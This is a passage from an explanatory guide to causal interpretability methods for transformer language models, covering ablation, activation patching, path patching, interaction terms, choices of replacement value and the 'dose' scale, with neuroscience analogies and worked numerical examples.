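Neuropsychologists cannot see the components of a patient's mind, so they use dissociations to argue that separate components exist. Network researchers already know that heads A and B in a transformer are separate parts, but not what each contributes. A double dissociation that passes the same-task comparison supports the claim that A matters more than B for task 1 and B matters more than A for task 2. It also makes general damage and a difference in task difficulty poor explanations of the results. The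 two tasks may still share most of their other components, and head A may serve many tasks that nobody tested.

Testing more tasks reduces that last uncertainty. *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends a grid with a row for each circuit (a set of components proposed to explain one behaviour) and a column for each task. Each cell records how much ablating that circuit harms that task. If ablating each circuit mainly harms its own task, the large numbers lie on the diagonal. A row of large numbers suggests that the circuit is a shared resource or a bottleneck, while a column of large numbers suggests that the task depends on many parts of the network. According to the guide, most published evaluations report only the diagonal.

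### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a task if the model cannot do the task without it. It is sufficient if its signal produces the behaviour when the other components under study supply nothing useful. The limp leg Magendie observed was evidence that the front roots are necessary for movement. The convulsing muscles Bell observed were evidence that activity in a front root is sufficient to cause movement.

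Ablation tests necessity. A researcher can test sufficiency by activation patching in the restoring direction. The model first runs on a changed prompt for which it no longer gives the original answer. The researcher then inserts the component's activation from the original prompt and calculates how much of the lost score returns:

share restored = (score after patching − score on changed prompt) ÷ (score on original prompt − score on changed prompt)

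If the original prompt scores 4, the changed prompt 0 and the patched run 3, patching the component has restored 75% of the score. A stricter test of a whole circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives, because in a restoration test intact components outside the circuit may contribute to the result.

A component can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, a component with a perfect substitute is sufficient but not necessary, while one that only supplies an input to a later step is necessary but not sufficient. Cutting two components together helps to tell these cases apart.

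### Cutting both

Let *Y* be the score on one task. The interaction between components A and B is

interaction = *Y*(intact) − *Y*(A cut) − *Y*(B cut) + *Y*(both cut)

The interaction between A and B equals the loss from cutting A plus the loss from cutting B, minus the loss from cutting both. If it is zero, the two effects add up. A negative interaction means the double cut does more harm than the two single cuts added together, and a positive one means it does less. Some papers reverse the sign, so readers should check the definition before comparing results.

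Three toy cases show the range, on a scale where 1 is perfect performance and 0 is complete failure:

| Case | Intact | A cut | B cut | Both cut | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Either part suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both parts needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

When either A or B is enough to perform the task, cutting only one has no effect on performance. A researcher who ablated every component one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was involved in the task. Their role appears only when both are cut, and the model then fails completely.

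When both parts are needed, cutting either one reduces the score to 0. The single cuts therefore show that each part matters, but they cannot separate the two roles. The pair of attention heads that complete a repeated phrase could behave this way, since they do different jobs but losing either one ruins the result. The double cut also gives a score of 0 and adds no information, so the researcher has to examine what each head reads and writes.

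The same four scores can also be used to test sufficiency. If both parts are cut and A alone is restored, only B remains cut, and the score rises by 0.5 in the independent case, by 1 when either part suffices and by 0 when both are needed. Removing A from the intact model lowers the score by 0.5, 0 and 1 respectively. In every case, the loss from removing A minus the gain from restoring it equals the interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for activation patching, with the rest of the model in the place of B. The effect of disrupting a component in a normal run differs from the effect of restoring it in a disrupted run by exactly the interaction, so a researcher who uses only one of the two methods may rank components misleadingly.

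Magendie's results fit the additive pattern because each function depended on one set of roots, whether or not the other was intact. Movement scores 1 with nothing cut, 1 with the back roots cut, 0 with the front roots cut and 0 with both cut, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. The interaction for feeling is also 0.

Different causes can produce the same interaction. Monkeys stopped using an arm after surgeons removed its feeling, but went back to using both arms if neither could feel. If use of the left arm counts as 1 and disuse as 0, the scores are roughly 1 with nothing cut, 0 with the left arm's sensory nerves cut, 1 with the right arm's cut and 1 with both cut. The interaction is +1, as in the case where both parts are needed, but here the second cut restored a behaviour that the first had abolished. The four scores distinguish the two cases, so researchers should report them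 along with the interaction.

Averaging over prompts can also hide interactions. Suppose that either part suffices on half of the prompts and that both parts are needed on the other half. The average score is 1 with nothing cut, 0.5 with either part cut and 0 with both cut, the same as for two independent contributions. The average interaction is 0, although no prompt has an interaction of 0. Calculating the interaction for each prompt before averaging shows that the prompts differ.

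The measured interaction also depends on the scale. If each single cut halves a score of 1 and the double cut reduces it to a quarter, the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. On a logarithmic scale, where halving always subtracts the same amount, the interaction is 0. So two components may look independent in logits but interact in probabilities, or the reverse. A drastic change in outcome, such as a catastrophic double cut when each single cut is harmless, is safer evidence of an interaction than a small departure from zero.

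Finally, double cuts can fail to reveal redundancy among three components. If any one of the three can do a job, the score stays at 1 after every single or double cut, and the model fails only when all three are cut. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of cutting a group includes a separate interaction term for every subset of two or more components, so tests of individuals and pairs need not predict it. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and the number grows quickly for larger sets, so researchers need some reason to suspect particular components before they start cutting.

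## Choosing what to cut and which tasks to test

A researcher who suspects that part of a model matters must still decide how much to cut. Ideally, the cut removes one pathway and little else, as cutting a spinal root does.

Cutting whole layers is usually too coarse. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, corrupted the input to a transformer that predicts values in tables, then replaced the entire residual stream after one layer with its values from a clean run. This restored the correct prediction almost completely, whichever of the 18 layers they chose. Everything the later layers use passes through the residual stream, so this result could not show which layer computed the prediction.

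Attention heads are a natural next step down because, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, each head in a layer computes independently of the others. But heads and MLP layers can also be too coarse. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the heads and MLP layers that mattered most for each of six tasks, then ablated them. With one scoring method, ablating a task's own set reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set did. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. When they ablated individual neurons instead, the gaps rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. In one model, the six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers, which probably do general work that almost any task needs.

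A different drawback of neurons is that the important ones change from prompt to prompt. The neurons that mattered on at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of those that mattered on a typical prompt. For heads and MLP layers, the figure was 78% or 89%, depending on the scoring method. Still, a small, stable set of neurons can be worth cutting. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) picked the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six larger models. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, such as language or formal reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

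A researcher can also cut a single connection between two components or, when one component serves many functions, a direction in activation space. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with large pieces, moving to smaller ones, and testing connections last.

### Cutting one connection

Suppose head A marks each position in a text with the identity of the previous token, and two later heads read these marks. Head B uses them to complete names, as in the prompt about Anna Reed. Head C uses them to detect that "good" follows "not", which helps the model continue "The film was not good. In fact, it was" with "bad" rather than "great". Ablating A harms both tasks, even if the researcher only wanted to know how B gets its information.

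Path patching solves this problem by changing what B receives from A while C still receives A's normal output. In the version that Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt with different names, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again, but replace A's output with its output from the altered prompt. Hold every other head at its saved output from the original prompt, so that no head between A and B can pass the change along. Record the input that now reaches B.
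3. Run the original prompt a last time with A intact, but give B the recorded input. Let B and everything after it compute as usual, and measure the score.

In the last run, B looks for a mark that says "Anna" and finds one for a different name, while C reads the correct marks. With invented scores, the results might be:

| What is cut | Name task (logit difference) | "Not good" task (logit difference) |
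|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Head A | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Only the connection from A to B | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Only the connection from A to C | 4.1 | 0.3 |

Cutting only the connection from head A to B is closer to what Magendie did. A spinal root is a connection, and the cord still works after a surgeon cuts the root. Ablating the whole of head A is more like Bell's first attempts, on the cord itself. But a root is a physical strand, while A and B communicate through a residual stream that every component shares. The cut exists only in the calculation of B's input, so the researcher has to define what counts as the connection. For example, Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers between A and B recompute, so their cut also covers signals that travel from A to B through those layers.

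Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look identical when a researcher ablates whole heads. Head A might affect the answer only through head B, or it might affect the answer directly while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that cutting the direct connection from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by giving each receiving component its own copy of the sending component's output. They tested the standard two-step account of how models complete repeated phrases and found that, in a small two-layer model, its paths explained only 28.2% of the copying heads' effect. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%. Cutting only the connection in the standard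 account would therefore leave other contributing paths intact.

### Finding candidates

The most direct way to find candidates is to patch each component or connection in turn and record how much the score changes. ACDC, an automated version from 2023, works backward from the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how ACDC patches each connection, discards it if the score changes by less than a set threshold, and otherwise examines the connections that feed into it. This is slow because each connection needs its own run, and even GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 connections, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

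Researchers therefore often estimate the effects:

estimated effect = (activation on altered prompt − activation on original prompt) × slope of the score with respect to the activation

A single backward pass gives the slopes for all components. The estimate would be exact if the score changed linearly with the activation, but it usually doesn't. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on one task, the estimates accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. The estimates still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, because finding a circuit depends more on ranking the connections correctly than on the exact size of each effect.

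The results depend heavily on the scoring method, however. Li and Subramani compared two fast methods, measuring overlap as the number of components two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one. The two methods' sets for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the list more than changing the task did. It is safer to treat these scores as a shortlist, as *AtP* (2024), an earlier Google DeepMind paper, proposed. Han and colleagues also chose their neurons by estimate, but then ablated them to measure the real effect.

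Another approach is to compare activity on two kinds of input, such as ordinary sentences and lists of nonsense words, and pick the components that respond more to one kind. Neuroscientists use the same method to find language areas in the brain. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) uses a related method, which groups heads that are active together and then tests each group by ablation. Ablation is essential because activity is weak evidence that a component matters. In the first layer of the table-predicting model, Gupta and colleagues found two heads with equally narrow attention, but ablating only one of them had a large effect.

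Single components found by searching, like pairs, can score highly by chance, so they also need to be tested on new prompts. Suppose that none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small affects a task, but each measured effect contains a random error because the set of prompts is limited. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest measured effect will typically be more than two and a half standard errors above zero. Ablating that head again on the same prompts would reproduce the same error.

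Li and Subramani chose components on 1,000 prompts and tested them on 200 others, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) also uses separate prompts for choosing and testing. A more demanding test changes the kind of prompt as well. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines heads that let a misleading cue, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, change a model's answer. The researchers ranked heads on three kinds of cue and patched the top eight on a fourth. Recovery scores were 0.81 to 0.98 in a Llama model and 0.60 to 0.75 in a Gemma model, while random sets of heads averaged 0.01 to 0.06. The chosen heads clearly have some function that is common to all four kinds of cue.

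### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

A researcher can patch in two directions. What Heimersheim and Nanda call noising corrupts a component in a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising restores a component in a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. When the researcher patches only one component at a time, noising misses redundant components, and denoising misses components that are needed together.

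Automated searches also have these blind spots, but in different ways. Suppose ACDC corrupts connections one at a time and reaches a redundant pair, A and B. Corrupting A doesn't change the behaviour, so ACDC discards it. A stays corrupted, so corrupting B now breaks the behaviour, and ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. The slope method misses both, because slightly weakening either one doesn't change the score.

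Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, proposed running every search twice, once by corrupting connections and once by restoring them, and comparing the results. Connections that appear only when corrupting are probably jointly needed, those that appear only when restoring are probably redundant, and those that appear both times contribute independently. They checked this in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection did little in the groups labelled redundant, but did about as much harm as removing two in the groups labelled jointly needed. The labels depend on where the researcher sets the cutoff. If one search returns a much longer list than the other, some independent connections will be mislabelled, so Chen and colleagues kept the lists equal in length.

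How much the two directions disagree also depends on the altered prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on a task from Wang and colleagues, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the altered prompt swapped the two names, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads in the two directions were almost identical (correlation 0.92). When the altered prompt used three unrelated names instead, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. One head that copies the answer ranked first by restoring but twelfth by corrupting. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by corrupting, but between 19th and 139th by restoring. Restoring one of these nine does little if the rest of the model is still processing a prompt in which no name repeats.

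When the two directions agree on very similar prompts, it may only be because the prompts do not vary the information that would reveal a disagreement. For example, swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated, so heads that detect repetition show almost no effect. Four such heads would then drop out of the top 26, including one that ranked second with unrelated names.

### Four kinds of task

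To test two routes, a researcher needs at least one task of each of four kinds. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, provide good examples of three of them. They proposed that language models copy text by two routes, one that copies individual tokens and one that copies the meanings of whole words. Let A be the token route and B the meaning route. The verb task from earlier can serve as the fourth kind, and if the proposal is right, the results should look like this:

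| Which route should serve the task | Example | A cut | B cut | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | Copying random tokens | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Only B | Translating a list of words | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Either | Copying a list of English words | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Neither | Choosing "are" after "The keys to the old cabinet" | Survives | Survives | Survives |

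The researcher should have a reason to expect each row before making any cut. If a task counts as "only A" because it failed when A was cut, the experiment can't show that A is specific to it. Feucht and colleagues could base their expectations on the tasks themselves, since random tokens have no meaning to copy and a translation usually begins with a different token from the original word. They excluded word pairs that begin with the same token because the token route could have supplied the start of the answer. They also used separate prompts to choose their heads, measuring how much restoring each head helped the model copy a random token or continue a multi-token name.

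Tasks that should depend only on A or only on B test for a double dissociation and check whether each cut worked. If the model can still copy random tokens after the researcher cuts A, then A may be the wrong route, the cut may be incomplete, or another component may have taken over. Sometimes one task can measure the effects of both cuts. *Translation Heads* (2026) describes two groups of heads in a model translating from English to French. When the researchers ablated one group, the model mixed French with English and other languages. When they ablated the other, it still wrote in French but lost part of the meaning.

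A task that the model could do through either route tests for redundancy. If the model can still do it with both routes cut, there is probably a third route. If it can't, the double cut may have damaged the whole model. The two tasks that each depend on one route can't settle this, because they should fail as well. Only a task that should need neither route can show that the model still works.

That fourth kind of task can overturn a claim that looks convincing without it. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), ablating the ten heads that contributed most to translation in each of two models harmed translation into all eight languages about twice as much as ablating random heads in the same layers. But it also harmed the models' judgments of whether sentences were acceptable and their answers to multiple-choice questions, so these heads probably do more general work rather than specialising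 in translation. By contrast, in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating a single head cut one model's accuracy on a swearing task from 100% to 18.2% but lowered its performance on general tasks by only 0.2 points.

One unrelated task may not be enough, because a cut can affect something that two tasks share by accident. If every answer to the "only A" task is a name and every answer to the "neither" task is a verb, the cut may have impaired the model's ability to produce names. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) therefore includes control tasks that have the same answer but need a different computation, and others that share only the format. Its selectivity score for a head is the damage to the target tasks minus the largest damage to any other group of tasks. Subtracting the average damage would be more lenient,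 since many unaffected tasks could offset severe damage to one.

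## Making the cut: what to put in place of the removed signal

When Magendie cut a root, the fibres beyond the cut stopped carrying signals, just as resting nerve fibres are often silent. A network has no such resting state. Later layers compute with whatever a component adds to the residual stream, so a researcher who removes its output has to supply another value, even if that value is zero. Some of the damage from an ablation may therefore come from the new value rather than from the loss of the old one.

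### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero is the simplest replacement and requires no other data. Kadem and Zheng trace its use on attention heads to a 2019 study that set each of the 144 heads in the language model BERT to zero and found that most contributed little. Setting a component to zero is also the right test for someone who wants to delete it permanently, for example to make a model smaller.

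But zero is an odd value for an attention head, which always writes a weighted average of something, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. The head's output has two parts:

output on this prompt = average output + deviation on this prompt

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its deviation from that average, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. Later layers were trained with the average always present, so removing it can disrupt computations unrelated to the task. Many MLP neurons often output nearly zero, so zero is a more ordinary value for them.

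For mean ablation, the researcher must choose which texts to average over. For head A, which copies "Reed" forward in the name task, an average over unrelated texts removes nearly everything the head contributes. An average over many prompts of the same form, with different names, removes "Reed" but may preserve the information that some surname comes next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, state the general rule that mean ablation deletes what varies across the reference texts and keeps what is constant. Averaging over prompts of the same form is therefore useful for studying how the model picks the right surname, but not for studying why it gives a surname at all.

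A component's average output can also be a value it never produces. If a neuron outputs 10 after plural nouns and 0 after singular ones, its mean over a balanced set of prompts is 5. Resample ablation avoids this by copying the component's output from another prompt, chosen at random, so the neuron gets either 0 or 10. But the copied output carries details of the other prompt. The result also depends on which prompt is chosen, so the researcher has to repeat the test with several.

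Resampling usually disturbs the network more than mean ablation does. If a neuron's output has variance *s*², mean ablation typically changes it by *s*. Resampling changes it by the difference between two independent draws, which has variance 2*s*², so the typical change is √2 × *s*, about 41% larger. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compared the two methods on 12 parts of an image classifier. The methods ranked the parts almost identically (correlation 0.96), but resampling did significantly more damage in seven cases and significantly less in none.

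Counterfactual ablation is activation patching from a matched prompt, such as the one about Anna Stone. The two prompts are nearly identical except for the surname, so the replacement changes little else. But researchers have to design pairs for each task. The new value also still depends on the original prompt, so it may preserve information that a true ablation would remove.

### Optimal ablation

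Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. The replacement deletes information the model needed, and it may insert false information, which they call spoofing. If head A's new output comes from a prompt about Anna Cole, the model loses "Reed" and gains "Cole". The logit difference between the two names then falls further than it would if the head had contributed no name, and only the part of the fall caused by the deletion measures what the head was contributing.

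To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with a constant chosen to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. They start from the component's mean output on the task and adjust it by gradient descent. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one.

No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. The proof is short. Resampling amounts to using a different constant on each draw, and the average damage over many constants cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. If another such method does more harm than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small on Wang and colleagues' task about Mary and John:

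| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Agreement with counterfactual ablation (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the typical head or MLP layer, nearly 90% of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero rather than a better constant. Zero ablation also agreed least with counterfactual ablation on which components mattered most.

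Optimal ablation takes more compute because it requires a separate search for each component and task. It also complicates the four-condition design, because the best constant for A may change when B is cut. If the researcher searches again for the double cut, the calculated interaction will partly reflect the new constants. It is safer to fix the replacement values once and use them in all four conditions. With resampling, that means using the same donor prompts throughout.

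### How much the choice matters

Miller and colleagues tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed for the Mary and John task. They ablated everything outside the circuit and measured its faithfulness, the share of the model's logit difference that survived. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using mean ablation. Resampling lowered the score, and cutting connections instead of whole components raised it. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%, which would have made the same circuit look much less convincing. Averaging over more prompts also raised the score.

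There may be no single right replacement for a removed signal, as a tiny transformer with a known program shows. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt of a given length. Resampling therefore replaces the signal with an identical copy, and the connection appears irrelevant. Zero ablation destroys the signal, which makes the same connection appear essential. An earlier test had penalized three automated search methods for missing such connections, because its answer key was based on zero ablation while the methods used resampling. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against a key based on resampling, all three got perfect scores.

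A similar problem arose in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for interpretability methods. *MIB* used one fast scoring method with different replacements to find circuits in GPT-2 small, then measured how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's. The average distance was 0.03 with counterfactual replacements, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But *MIB* also used counterfactual replacements to calculate these distances, which favoured the circuits found with them. In a model trained to use a known circuit, counterfactual replacements did worst. They scored 0.73 at recovering the circuit's connections, compared with 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.78 for means, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

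Strong effects depend less on the choice of replacement. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that cutting the five heads most important for maths word problems lowered a Llama model's performance on those problems by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. Performance on general tasks fell by only 1.0 point with either method. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and found that the first MLP layer mattered most for recalling facts whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value from another prompt, although the sizes of the effects changed with the method.

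Smaller effects need more care. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components to preserve performance when it set the rest to zero than when it set them to their means. *Thinking Sparks!* chose zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation it could run barely distinguished one group of heads from another. This reason is risky because the clearer differences may come from the zeros themselves. But the study treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

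### Activations that never occur naturally

Resampling gives each component a natural value, but the combination of values may still be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple geometric case. Suppose that two neurons' natural outputs, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), both on the disc's edge. Combining the first neuron's output from the first prompt with the second neuron's output from the second prompt gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes, in which every value of one neuron can occur with every value of the other.

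Unnatural combinations can do damage that has little to do with what the component was computing. Kousar and Zia tested for this by taking the change that mean ablation makes and shuffling its numbers among the channels. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the component does. In the smallest of their three MambaVision models, an image classifier, cutting one part lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly as much. Depending on location, a disturbance of the same size lowered accuracy by as much as 0.58 points at one part and as little as 0.08 at another.

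So a component may look important only because it sits at a sensitive point in the network. But in DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, the true ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled one in five of 12 layers. When Kousar and Zia cut all six attention parts of the MambaVision model at once, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes that preserved the alignment between the parts. Accuracy therefore depended on what those parts specifically computed, which cutting them one at a time hardly showed.

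Unnatural activations can also switch on parts of a network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three units that sorts inputs into class A or class B. It chooses A if any of the units is active. The third unit adds the first two numbers of the input and subtracts the last two, and outputs zero if the result is negative:

| Input | Third unit before the cutoff at zero | Third unit's output |
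|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| First class B input plus the average difference between the classes: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third unit is inactive for every natural input. In the last row, the researcher tries to turn a B into an A by adding the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The network switches to A, but only because the third unit becomes active. The researcher would probably conclude that the added vector works the way class A normally does, although no natural A uses that unit. In an ablation, the same mechanism could lower a score by activating a unit that plays no part in the task.

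Many unnatural activations are harmless because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. Others leave the answer unchanged on the prompts a researcher tests but change it on other prompts. In an extended version of the small network, the altered input still gives A in some contexts but gives a third answer, C, in contexts where a natural input would not. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing in several contexts and reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range.

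However, that distance alone is a poor guide. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways that were silent on every test prompt in four language models. They switched the pathways off to find which interventions depended on them. The distance from the nearest natural activation did little to identify interventions that produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", it did worse than guessing in every model.

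A better test is to check the effect on later neurons. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This caught most of the planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

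The problem seems to be uncommon in ordinary models. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons leaving their usual range. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where a search for a direction that would change the verb had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30% of that search's successes looked suspicious. In the models with planted pathways, Liu and Chen also found that interventions optimised to produce an answer often used those pathways. Optimal ablation also involves a search, so it might find a constant that does little damage for the wrong reason, but they did not test this.

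### The dose scale

A replacement can also do something quite different from what the researcher intended. Setting a neuron to zero may leave its signal partly in place, remove it, or send the opposite signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula that distinguishes these cases. It needs a pair of prompts, *x* and *x′*, that differ in one respect and have opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let *a*(*x*) and *a*(*x′*) be the neuron's activations on the two prompts. Then

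*m* = [*a*(*x*) + *a*(*x′*)] ÷ 2

*D* = *a*(*x′*) − *a*(*x*)

The midpoint *m* represents what the two prompts have in common, and *D* is how strongly the neuron distinguishes them. Replacing the activation on *x* by a value *v* gives

dose = 2(*m* − *v*) ÷ *D*

If *v* is the original activation, *a*(*x*), the dose is +1 and the signal is intact. If *v* is midway between *a*(*x*) and *a*(*x′*), the dose is 0, and the neuron no longer indicates which of the two prompts the model was given. If *v* is *a*(*x′*), the dose is −1, and the neuron carries the signal for the opposite answer.

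Suppose that *a*(*x*) = 4 and *a*(*x′*) = 2. Then *m* = 3 and *D* = −2, which gives these doses on *x*:

| Replacement value | Calculation | Dose | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2(3 − 4) ÷ −2 | +1 | Intact |
| 3 | 2(3 − 3) ÷ −2 | 0 | Neutral |
| 2 | 2(3 − 2) ÷ −2 | −1 | Inverted |
| 0 | 2(3 − 0) ÷ −2 | −3 | Three times a full inversion |

A researcher who sets this neuron to zero on *x* intends to remove its signal but instead reverses it and triples its strength. On *x′*, where *D* is +2, zero gives a dose of +3, which triples the original signal without reversing it. The model might then fail on *x* and become more confident on *x′*, and an average over both prompts could hide much of the effect.

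Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference set contains equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, but individual pairs can be far from 0. Suppose the overall mean is 3 and the neuron's activations on another pair are 3.6 and 3.2. The midpoint is 3.4 and *D* is −0.4, so the dose on the first prompt is 2(3.4 − 3) ÷ −0.4 = −2. The formula divides by *D*, so pairs the neuron barely distinguishes can get very large doses. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction when they applied mean ablation to the neurons that mattered most for judging statements true or false in four language models.

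Resampling from a balanced set is about equally likely to draw a donor of the same kind as the prompt or of the opposite kind. In the first example, a typical donor of the same kind supplies about 4 and leaves the signal intact, while one of the opposite kind supplies about 2 and inverts it. The average dose is close to 0, but hardly any prompt receives a dose of 0. The individual draws are therefore a better guide than the average to what happens without the signal, because the average mixes runs that leave the signal intact with runs that completely reverse it.

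The scale applies most simply to a component that outputs a single number and a task with two possible answers. A dose of 0 removes only the difference between the paired prompts, so whatever they share remains. The midpoint can also be an unnatural value, as with the neuron that outputs either 0 or 10.

### Running several doses

Solving the formula for *v* shows what value delivers a chosen dose:

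*v* = *m* − dose × *D* ÷ 2

In the example, a dose of +½ means replacing the neuron's value with 3.5, and a dose of −½ means replacing it with 2.5. Ahmad and colleagues tested eight doses: +1, +½, 0, −½, −1, −3, −5 and −7. They treat the range from +1 to −1 as natural because the replacement lies between values that the neuron takes on the two prompts. Within that range, most of the later components they studied responded roughly linearly. Below −1, the responses levelled off. The roughly linear response bears on whether networks really compensate for ablations.

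Running several doses can separate two neurons that look alike under zero ablation. In this invented case, zero happens to give both neurons a dose of −3:

| Dose | Score when neuron 1 is changed | Score when neuron 2 is changed |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| +½ | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| −½ | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| −3 | −1.6 | −1.5 |

Removing neuron 1's signal halves the score, while removing neuron 2's signal hardly affects it. A test that only set each neuron to zero would make them look equally important. Neuron 2 lowers the score only when its activation is far outside its natural range, so that drop is little evidence of what the neuron normally does.

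The effect of a single large change is also a poor guide to the effects of smaller ones. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, moved a model's internal state from its value on a clean prompt towards its value on a damaged one, in steps of 25%. The change in the output was close to a straight-line prediction after the first step, but often not after the full change, especially on prompts where the damage made the model answer incorrectly.

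The same caution applies to double cuts because, according to Ahmad and colleagues, the interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found on the Mary and John task grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. Two components might interact strongly under zero ablation but only weakly at a dose of 0. A careful tester calculates each component's dose before looking at any scores, then runs the single and double cuts at the same doses and reports the interaction at each one.

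An attention head outputs a vector rather than a single number, but the researcher can still move the whole output in steps from its value on *x* to its value on *x′*. Moving it halfway corresponds to a dose of 0, and moving it all the way corresponds to a dose of −1. For tasks without natural pairs, the best available check is to repeat the four conditions with at least two kinds of replacement. If cutting A harms only the name task under mean ablation but harms both tasks under zero ablation, the zeros may have caused the damage to the second task.

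## Measuring the loss and ruling out general damage

After choosing what to replace a head's output with, a researcher still has to insert the replacement at the right point in the code and choose a score that can detect the damage. The researcher also has to compare the result with ablations of other heads, which might do just as much harm. Juli Huang checked these steps in GPT-2 small for *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, and each check changed the conclusion.

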